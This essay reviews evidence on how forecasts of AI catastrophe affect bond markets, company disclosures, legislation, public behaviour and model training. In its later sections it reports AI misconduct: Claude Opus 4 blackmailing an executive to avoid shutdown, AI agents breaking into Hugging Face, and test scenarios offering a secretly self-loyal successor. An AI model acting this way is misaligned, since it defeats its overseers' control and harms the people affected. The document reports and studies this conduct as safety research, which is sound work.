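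The theory also has gaps. Expecting a catastrophe that leaves survivors may lower rates, since people who fear hard times save more. Most of the forecasts in the LEAP survey are about killing a tenth of humanity, which would leave survivors, so it is unclear whether they would raise or lower rates. Uncertainty about growth can lower rates for the same reason. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues acknowledge a related exception in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). If AI brings new goods that people want as much as anything they have now, people will still want money in the future and will keep saving.

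### Bond prices around AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tests whether AI news affects American government bonds. It measures how yields (the interest rates that bond prices imply) changed in the weeks around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. The simple theory predicts that long-term yields will rise if a release convinces investors that powerful AI is closer.

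Bond yields fell instead. The average decline exceeded a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they found that declines this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time in the 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13 percent of the time in the 30 days either side. The evidence is therefore only suggestive.

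They also divided the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus then expected general AI sooner or later than before. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which the expected date was sooner, and much less around the other 13. This makes it more likely that the bond market was reacting to AI, but it makes the direction harder to explain. On the simple theory, the fall in yields means that good news about AI progress made investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) less likely. The average release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Thirty such releases would have lowered that yearly chance by about 3 points. Unless it rose again between releases, investors must have started out thinking an extreme outcome far more likely than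 any other evidence suggests.

Other explanations for falling bond yields don't require investors to be pessimistic about growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labor. In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. The gains go largely to people who own shares, and the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Faster growth could also make it easier for the American government to pay its debts, which would make its bonds safer and lead investors to accept lower yields. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Howard Kung, James Paron and a colleague, explores alternatives to the pessimistic reading.

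Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that bond yields fell around the release of models that companies kept under their own control but rose around the release of models that anyone could download. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that they can't tell from their data what investors expect it to do. Bond yields are therefore poor evidence of whether investors expect doom, since yields could fall because investors fear extinction less, fear unemployment more or trust the Treasury more.

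### What economists expect

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems. For a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected the American economy to grow 2.5 percent a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

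On average, the economists gave a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even in a rapid scenario like LEAP's, they expected growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent and the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth. The wider group of experts attributed about half of that fall in the workforce, roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

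Putting 3.5 percent growth into the formula gives a real interest rate of 4.5 percent, only one and a half points above the slow-change figure. Low interest rates are therefore roughly what we should see if investors share economists' expectations. The technology companies seem to be betting on faster growth than that, but a company can spend heavily in pursuit of a huge payoff without thinking it likely. A one-in-five chance may be enough, especially if its managers fear that a rival will get there first.

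Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. The LEAP and tournament figures showed the same pattern in disagreement about catastrophe. This limits the effect on investment of forecasts about how quickly AI will advance, because an economist can accept such a forecast and still expect hospitals and law firms to change slowly.

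### Is talk of doom marketing?

Serazio, Ball and Newport each suspect that warnings of extinction help AI companies sell their products or raise money. The risk of extinction gives investors little reason to put their money elsewhere, because every investment would be worthless to them if they were dead. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Anthropic's shares and bonds, which would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

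Suppose investors expect a share in an AI company to be worth $100 in ten years. A warning persuades them that there is a 10 percent chance of extinction before then, but also that AI is so powerful that the share will be worth $150 if they survive. On average, they now expect $135 from the share and only $90 from a government bond that would have paid $100. The warning has made AI shares more attractive and bonds less so. It would have the opposite effect if it mainly made investors expect strict regulation or lawsuits.

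If companies invented or exaggerated the danger of AI to sell it, the warnings should come mostly from people who profit from AI. They should be loudest when a company wants money and stop once they start costing the company money.

The first of these predictions fails. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, when there was no AI industry to advertise, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down the most advanced part of today's industry. Almost everyone has some stake, since authors sell books and nonprofits need donations, but these people don't gain from selling AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers.

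Some people who warn about AI have also acted against their own financial interests. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. He didn't know then that OpenAI would later drop the threat and let him keep them. The Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Such people are probably sincere, but a company can still benefit when a sincere employee says its product is powerful.

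When a company withholds a model, it is harder to tell whether the motive is caution or marketing. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of possible misuse. The decision brought OpenAI a lot of publicity, and it released the full model nine months later. Anthropic had a version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and OpenAI captured the market with ChatGPT that winter. The delay was expensive for Anthropic, which makes marketing a less likely motive in its case.

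### What Anthropic told its investors

Before Anthropic's share offering, The State of AI, a small news site, argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing" for the company to discuss, and that the offering would change this. A company selling shares in the United States must file a prospectus describing the risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them.

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks, while SpaceX, which also develops AI, had used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned that its models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail to stay in operation.

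This is weaker evidence than it seems, because lawyers have good reason to list every conceivable danger. A company is more likely to get into trouble for leaving one out. Anthropic's choice of emphasis is more informative. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought the company was trying to sound as normal as possible. If doom were its best sales pitch to investors, the filing would probably have emphasized it. However, the founders did advertise their caution in a letter to prospective shareholders, writing that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. That supports a narrower version of the marketing claim, in which companies sell themselves as careful builders of a dangerous technology.

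Playing down the danger is also hard to reconcile with complete candor. Hubinger had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 percent weeks earlier, and investors would not have learned of that estimate from the prospectus as Mowshowitz describes it.

Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could also cost it money, with possible consequences including investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavorable visa decisions, according to Newsbeast's Greek summary of a Politico article. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic does not plan to slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. After the shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to make its systems safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure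 (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). A long delay that let a rival get ahead would be much better evidence of that commitment than either the disclosure to investors or Amodei's promise.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at a price above its first proposed range. The warnings evidently didn't deter investors, but the sale doesn't show whether they attracted any. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June with far fewer pages about risk, and Anthropic's revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, which is enough to explain most of investors' enthusiasm.

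### Money for safety research

Pessimistic expectations also lead donors and governments to fund research meant to prevent catastrophe. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute divided about $7 million of it among 37 projects. Britain set aside £100 million in 2023 for a government team that became its AI safety institute. In early 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million in grants for technical safety research over five months. Donors and ministers probably would not have funded this work if nobody had warned them.

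These sums are tiny compared with the money going into AI itself. The five technology companies now spend about $2.5 billion a day on property and equipment, which is equivalent to spending Musk's $10 million in six minutes and the British government's £100 million in a little over an hour. AI companies also pay for safety research, but they don't always keep their promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but disbanded the team less than a year later.

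*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety. Its model weighs the risk of extinction against the extra consumption AI could bring, and the results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk. The case for more spending doesn't depend on a very high P(doom). If another $1 billion of research lowered the chance of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 800,000 lives on average, at a cost of $1,250 each. But nobody knows whether $1 billion would achieve that reduction.

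Much of the future funding for AI safety may come from the AI boom. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gives employees special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If 1 percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion went to safety research, that would be $15 billion, more than a hundred times the British government's £100 million. But the value of such donations depends on the share price. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, so did a charitable fund that had been supporting AI safety research. A crash in AI shares could slow the development of dangerous systems but also reduce funding for research on how to control them.

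## Do warnings lead governments and the public to prevent the danger, or to give up?

Donors can pay for safety research, but only governments can make every AI company take precautions. Warnings may persuade governments to do that, or may persuade people that nothing will help. Governments have acted several times since 2023 after prominent warnings about AI, but it is harder to establish that the warnings were the reason.

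### The 2023 statement and the safety summits

The one-sentence statement about extinction came out at the end of May 2023. By early November, Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and both Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes. The statement had less influence than these dates suggest. Britain had announced the £100 million team that became its institute five weeks before the statement. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and ministers would probably have wanted their own experts on such systems even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

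There is better evidence that the statement changed how leaders talked. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026). Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the statement in his October speech announcing the safety institute. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The statement therefore plausibly helped turn a British plan to build expertise into an international discussion of catastrophe.

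Governments soon lost some of that interest. France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called the 2026 one the AI Impact Summit. In 2025 the British and American governments also dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. But the institutes continued to test AI models, so the warnings of 2023 still had a practical effect.

### From SB 1047 to later state laws

The link between warning and policy is clearer in California. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 statement, helped draft the state bill SB 1047, according to Bareis and colleagues. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to run safety tests and made them liable for some disasters. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

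Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after several AI companies opposed it. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models and might give people a false sense of security about the others.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The law now requires the largest developers to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. Catastrophic risks, as the law defines them, include a model evading its developer's control and contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

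No AI system had escaped control and killed 50 people when legislators wrote these laws, so they must have been acting on some kind of forecast. But they need not have believed that P(doom) was high, since even a small chance of disaster can justify asking a company to report its accidents.

### The calls and pauses of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first of these. His essay links to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of leading AI companies. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call to slow down. According to NDTV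 Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security, and later said this came at a "real competitive cost".

President Trump was less receptive. Axios reported him saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But two weeks later, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The White House also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Trump therefore accepted some of what people warning about AI had asked for, as long as no law required it.

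That record casts some doubt on a claim by Bareis and colleagues. They call Musk's alliance with Trump perhaps the most striking example of existential-risk thinking meeting political power, and say that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring such thinking to the center of American policy through their ties to Vice President JD Vance. Musk has warned about AI since 2014, but Andreessen is one of the best-known critics of such warnings. These alliances also don't show which of the men's beliefs Trump acts on.

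On November 30 Amodei asked for a law. His five proposals, as summarized in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), are:

- risk assessments before companies train or internally use advanced models
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- embedded evaluators
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps develop its successor
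- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further

Anthropic also acted on its own. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, paused the general release of new frontier models, and promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop future ones, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

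The training delay lasts at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei considers this very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice, and Anthropic wants the law to impose a wait at least four times as long on everyone. A company in the second of the two-developer games would behave this way, since it would go slowly only if its rivals had to do the same.

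Companies kept releasing new models in the meantime. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker.

OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue for limiting how far superintelligence can surpass people, and for raising the limit as safety methods improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman would let companies agree on the standards among themselves, and do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei would give these powers to public agencies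 or licensed outsiders.

Congress had passed no such law by early December, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled. That may change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further than Amodei by proposing to ban superintelligence. So far, the American response to the warnings of 2026 consists of voluntary promises, short delays and bills that may never pass.

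### Did forecasts or incidents move people?

In September, Amodei said he had changed his mind because of two things that had already happened. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He had worried about AI for a decade without concluding that the industry should slow down, and he still thinks the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 "made little sense". He argues that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so the extra time would have been wasted.

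But the break-in caused little economic damage and hurt nobody. It alarmed Amodei because he thought a similar swarm of agents could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Someone without that forecast could have treated the incident as an embarrassing security failure at one company. His alarm therefore depended on both the forecast and the incident.

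The history before 2023 also suggests that forecasts alone have little effect. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had published their warnings years earlier, but governments paid little attention to the risk of extinction from AI until millions of people had used ChatGPT. The chatbot had not caused large-scale harm, but it made powerful AI easier to imagine.

Earlier warnings probably made the 2026 response faster. When the agents broke into Hugging Face, METR was already testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, and it published an investigation in August, the month after the attack. Amodei could then name METR as the kind of organization that should put evaluators inside AI companies. People worried about losing control of AI had built this expertise before there was an incident to investigate, much as research on substitutes for CFCs had begun before scientists discovered the ozone hole.

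There were influences besides incidents and forecasts. Amodei published his second essay just after Anthropic's share offering and shortly before the change of control in Congress, when a company might want to help shape a law it expected anyway. He also wrote that no incident had caused the delay in training. This is evidence that Anthropic was willing to act before something else went wrong, but we have only the company's word for when training would otherwise have started.

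### What pessimistic policy could cost

Precautions can do harm even if the danger is real. Critics worry most about who would control the precautions. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes for pages about making AI trustworthy but never discusses how to make sure that the officials who could shut it down are trustworthy, according to Freedom Bunker. He adds that regulation designed for companies with many lawyers would let the biggest companies write the rules and keep newcomers out.

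In her 2026 book *Prophecy*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz treats predictions as instruments of power as well as guesses about the future. When The Irish Times asked whether doom forecasts do more harm than good, she answered that they increase risk because people give them so much attention and panic. She argues that frightened people may hand power to those who don't deserve it in return for a promise of safety. She warns about technology companies that sell "risk management while increasing systemic risk", and compares their executives to the bankers of 2008, who gambled mostly with other people's money.

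Defenders of regulation reply that AI companies already have this power and that voters did not give it to them. Without a law, a few executives decide how much danger everyone else should face. SB 53 also places its strictest duties on the largest developers, so a small company has little to fear from it. This answers Le Pogam's point about newcomers better than his point about officials, since an agency that can block a model could abuse that power, for example by favoring a company whose owner supports the government. Legislators could reduce that danger by writing the law to require public reasons for each decision and allow appeals to the courts. Véliz's worry applies more to voluntary accords, which leave the companies largely in charge of themselves, than to laws. She considers democracy one of humanity's greatest inventions, and an elected legislature is using it when it regulates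 AI companies.

Another possible drawback is secrecy. When a company withholds its best model, it keeps the model from independent researchers as well as criminals, and the public may not realize how capable AI has become. If the company continues to use the model internally, it gains an advantage over everyone else. Embedded evaluators would help only if they could publish what they found. OpenAI's promise to publish a measure of its models' progress is a small step toward openness, although Diario TI notes that outsiders can't verify the figures.

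Slower development also delays AI's benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, hopes AI will help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, 6 million more people would die for each year of delay. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Even someone who accepts LEAP's estimates could easily think a year of good research would lower it that much.

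The comparison depends on whether the delay reduces the danger at all. If Amodei is right about 2023, a year's pause then would have had all the drawbacks of a delay and almost no benefit. The same would be true of a law that slowed careful developers while reckless ones elsewhere carried on. A pessimistic forecast can be accurate and still lead to a harmful policy.

### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

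Many critics think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls such talk a very convenient way for companies to avoid dealing with known harms, and notes that the executives' warnings came as opposition to data centers was growing. *Nature*'s editors wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

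Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about its immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

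The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings. Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests:

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
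| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 (n.s.) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (n.s.) |

If extinction stories distracted readers from immediate harms, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and that effect did not reappear in the larger study a month later. Even after reading about extinction, participants still rated AI as more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

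The essay *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments support a somewhat narrower claim, that a few headlines did not reliably make readers less worried about present harms a few minutes later. Lennard's complaint is mainly about companies and politicians, whose time and money are limited. A legislature could neglect discrimination by AI systems because it spent a year on extinction risk, even if every voter remained just as concerned about both.

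California's record is some evidence against that version too. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, including ones on deepfakes and protecting workers. The legislature evidently had enough time to deal with present harms despite the long argument over catastrophic risk. We can't tell whether it would have passed more such bills without SB 1047.

Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that stories about extinction fail to mobilize people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find extinction hard to relate to their own lives. They report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI more effectively. Their groups have an interest in finding messages that work, but also in showing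 that campaigners need expert advice. If the findings are correct, a campaign against extinction may get more support by warning about these everyday harms, and the two kinds of warning would help each other rather than compete.

### Gloomy messages and costly action

Concern about a danger doesn't necessarily lead people to act. The largest relevant experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One used gloomy information about the effects of climate change to try to arouse negative emotions. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

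The gloomy material was the most effective at getting people to share information, increasing their willingness to post about climate change on social media by 12.1 percent. But the researchers also gave participants a tedious task, searching up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations, and each completed page paid for a real tree. None of the 11 approaches increased the number of trees, and four appeared to reduce it. Those four included the gloomy material and writing a letter to a member of a future generation, which had increased support for climate policy the most.

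These results don't establish that gloom makes people talk more and do less, because the four approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and some participants may have lost patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each approach took, some of the negative effects remained, but five other approaches now increased planting. No approach reduced support for climate policy, which we would expect to fall if the gloomy information had convinced people that action was pointless.

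Applying these results to AI requires even more caution. Participants already believed strongly in climate change, with an average rating of about 86 out of 100, whereas many people have never thought seriously about losing control of AI. Ordinary people also know some things they can do about climate change, such as using less energy. Whether AI causes a catastrophe would depend mostly on decisions by a few companies and governments, so support for policy may matter more than willingness to do a tedious task. A warning that makes people share information could also be useful if some of the readers are legislators.

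Even on climate, knowing that there is a problem and how much one contributes to it may not be enough to make people act. A later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint did not change their behavior, although other approaches did.

### When fear leads to action

Some people have made personal plans for a short future. Nate Soares of MIRI told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. When news of the 10 percent estimate spread in September 2026, *The Irish Times* jokingly asked why anyone would still invest in a pension. There is no good evidence that many people have stopped saving because of AI. Anyone who accepts the 10 percent figure should probably keep saving, since by that estimate there is a 90 percent chance of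 needing the money.

Soares also shows that someone can expect the worst and still try to prevent it. He and Yudkowsky published their appeal to governments that same year. He cut back on saving because he thought disaster was the most likely outcome, but campaigning made sense to him even with only a small chance of success.

Véliz also worries that frightened people become paralyzed. Whether they do depends on what they think they can achieve. Suppose someone believes that the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent and that public pressure could remove a tenth of the danger. Pressure would then lower the chance by 0.2 percentage points. After reading a frightening book, they put the chance at 20 percent but think pressure could remove only a hundredth of the danger. Pressure would still lower the chance by 0.2 points, so they have no more reason to act than before, even though they now think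 catastrophe is ten times as likely. If the book convinced them that pressure was useless, they would have no reason to act at all.

Psychologists have studied how people respond to frightening warnings for decades, mostly in health campaigns. In the 1960s, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students a booklet about the dangers of tetanus. Only 3 percent of those who got the booklet alone went for a vaccination, compared with 28 percent of those who also got a campus map showing the health center and a suggestion to plan their visit. Making the booklet more frightening did not increase vaccinations, but students who got the practical instructions without any frightening material did not go either. The main comparison included only about 60 students, so the percentages are imprecise.

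Later research supports the general idea. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who feel threatened try to reduce the danger if they think they can do so effectively, and otherwise try to reduce their fear, for example by denying the threat or avoiding the subject. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 127 articles and found that frightening messages generally changed attitudes and behavior. The messages worked better when they also told people what to do, but they did not backfire on average even without such advice.

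This is evidence against the claim that frightening people usually makes them give up. It doesn't prove that warnings about AI work, because a vaccination is quick and protects the person who gets it, whereas one voter's letter about AI changes very little. The closest equivalent to the campus map is probably a specific proposal, such as a bill that voters can ask their representatives to support. By that standard, Casar and Sanders's ban and Amodei's five proposals are more useful to a worried reader than a P(doom), whatever their merits as policy.

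Amodei also objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the danger depends on how people build and govern AI, and that with the right choices it can be very small. Véliz, who distrusts prediction in general, makes nearly the same point when she says that the future "gets produced", but she and Amodei differ on how much to trust the people building AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If good choices would not be enough, Amodei's message could encourage people to leave the problem to companies that say they have it under control, which is a different kind of inaction from giving up.

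A forecaster can reduce both dangers by stating the assumptions behind the number. A 95 percent chance of catastrophe whatever people do means that their efforts will almost certainly fail, but if the chance is 95 percent when governments do nothing, a treaty might be able to remove the danger. Headlines that report only the number leave out these assumptions, so readers can't tell whether action could help.

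## Does writing about dangerous AI make AI systems more dangerous?

Language models learn partly from forecasts of AI turning on people, so these forecasts might make AI more dangerous even if no investor, official or voter believed them.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in books, news stories, forum arguments and film scripts. To do this well, it has to learn how different people and characters behave, since a detective and a con artist would continue the same conversation differently. In the later stages, called post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by telling it that it is an AI, showing it examples of good answers and rewarding it for producing more of them. But by then the model has already learned from its training text what AIs tend to do. If the AIs in that text mostly deceive their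 makers and resist being shut down, the model may do the same when someone puts it in a similar situation, even if it has no hostility toward people.

In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Alex Turner called this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment". An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Turner suggested ways to prevent self-fulfilling misalignment, such as leaving the harmful text out of training or adding more text about AIs that behave well.

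Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a more general theory in *The Persona Selection Model*. They think pretraining teaches a model to play many characters, and post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, adds that humanlike behavior seems to be the default and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. If the theory is right, developers build an assistant largely from characters already in the pretraining text, so it matters which characters are there. Marks and colleagues recommend adding good AI characters to the training data.

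### Training models on good and bad stories

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues report what they call the first controlled test of Turner's hypothesis. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model learned from about 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then from another 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents.

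The four models differed in what their training text contained about AI. One trained on ordinary text. The researchers filtered most discussion of AI out of another's text, along with evil robots and similar fictional characters. The other two trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

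The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts about AI safety. Each question describes a scenario and offers one aligned and one misaligned option. One, based on *AI 2027*, asks the model to imagine designing its successor and choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated matching documents, about 2,800 of each kind per question. They generated none for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect would spread to new situations.

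Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned option this often:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Removing most of the text about AI from the training data lowered the share of misaligned choices by 14 points on the first set of questions and 18 on the second. But the filter removed neutral and favorable discussion of AI as well as warnings, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from removing pessimistic forecasts. The remaining data also contained almost nothing about how an AI might behave in a high-stakes situation, and Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had probably learned little about why an AI might deceive its developers.

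The bad stories had a much smaller effect than the good stories. They raised the rate at which the model chose the misaligned option from 45 to 51 percent on the questions they matched, and had no effect on the others. A model that guessed would choose that option half the time, so neither figure shows a general preference for behaving badly. The good stories moved the rate far below chance, and they worked just as well in situations they had not described.

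All four models then went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt about being helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good stories chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad stories throughout also did better than the ordinary model, with or without the prompt.

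That result counts against the simple claim that more writing about dangerous AI makes AI more dangerous. This model had trained on some seven million documents about AI behaving badly, yet after post-training it was safer on this test than a model that had not. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train away if the model saw a lot of it early on, as other researchers have found with toxic language. If so, some exposure to warnings might make an AI easier to correct.

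But when the researchers added bad stories only toward the end of pretraining, misalignment increased, and the increase lasted through post-training. Most web pages probably enter training more or less at random. However, developers often save text they consider especially good for the end, and that text could include a well-regarded essay about AI risk.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their test was simple. A model that picks the right answer from two options might still act differently when it has tools and a long task to finish, which these models were too weak to attempt. Their post-training left out reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, although leading companies now use a lot of it. The safety examples in their post-training were mostly about toxic language and dangerous requests from users rather than AIs deceiving their developers,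 so a company that targeted deception might have corrected the ordinary model too. They also trained each model only once, because each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip. Some of the differences may therefore be due to chance, which could explain a six-point rise but is unlikely to explain a 36-point drop.

### Why Claude blackmailed an executive

Anthropic has studied the same question in much larger models. In 2025 it published tests in which AI models worked for fictional companies and faced ethical dilemmas. In the best-known test, Claude learned from the company's email that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96 percent of trials. Models from other companies sometimes did the same.

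*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, longer technical version) discusses three possible explanations for this behavior. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by accident. Other training meant to make Claude more capable might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

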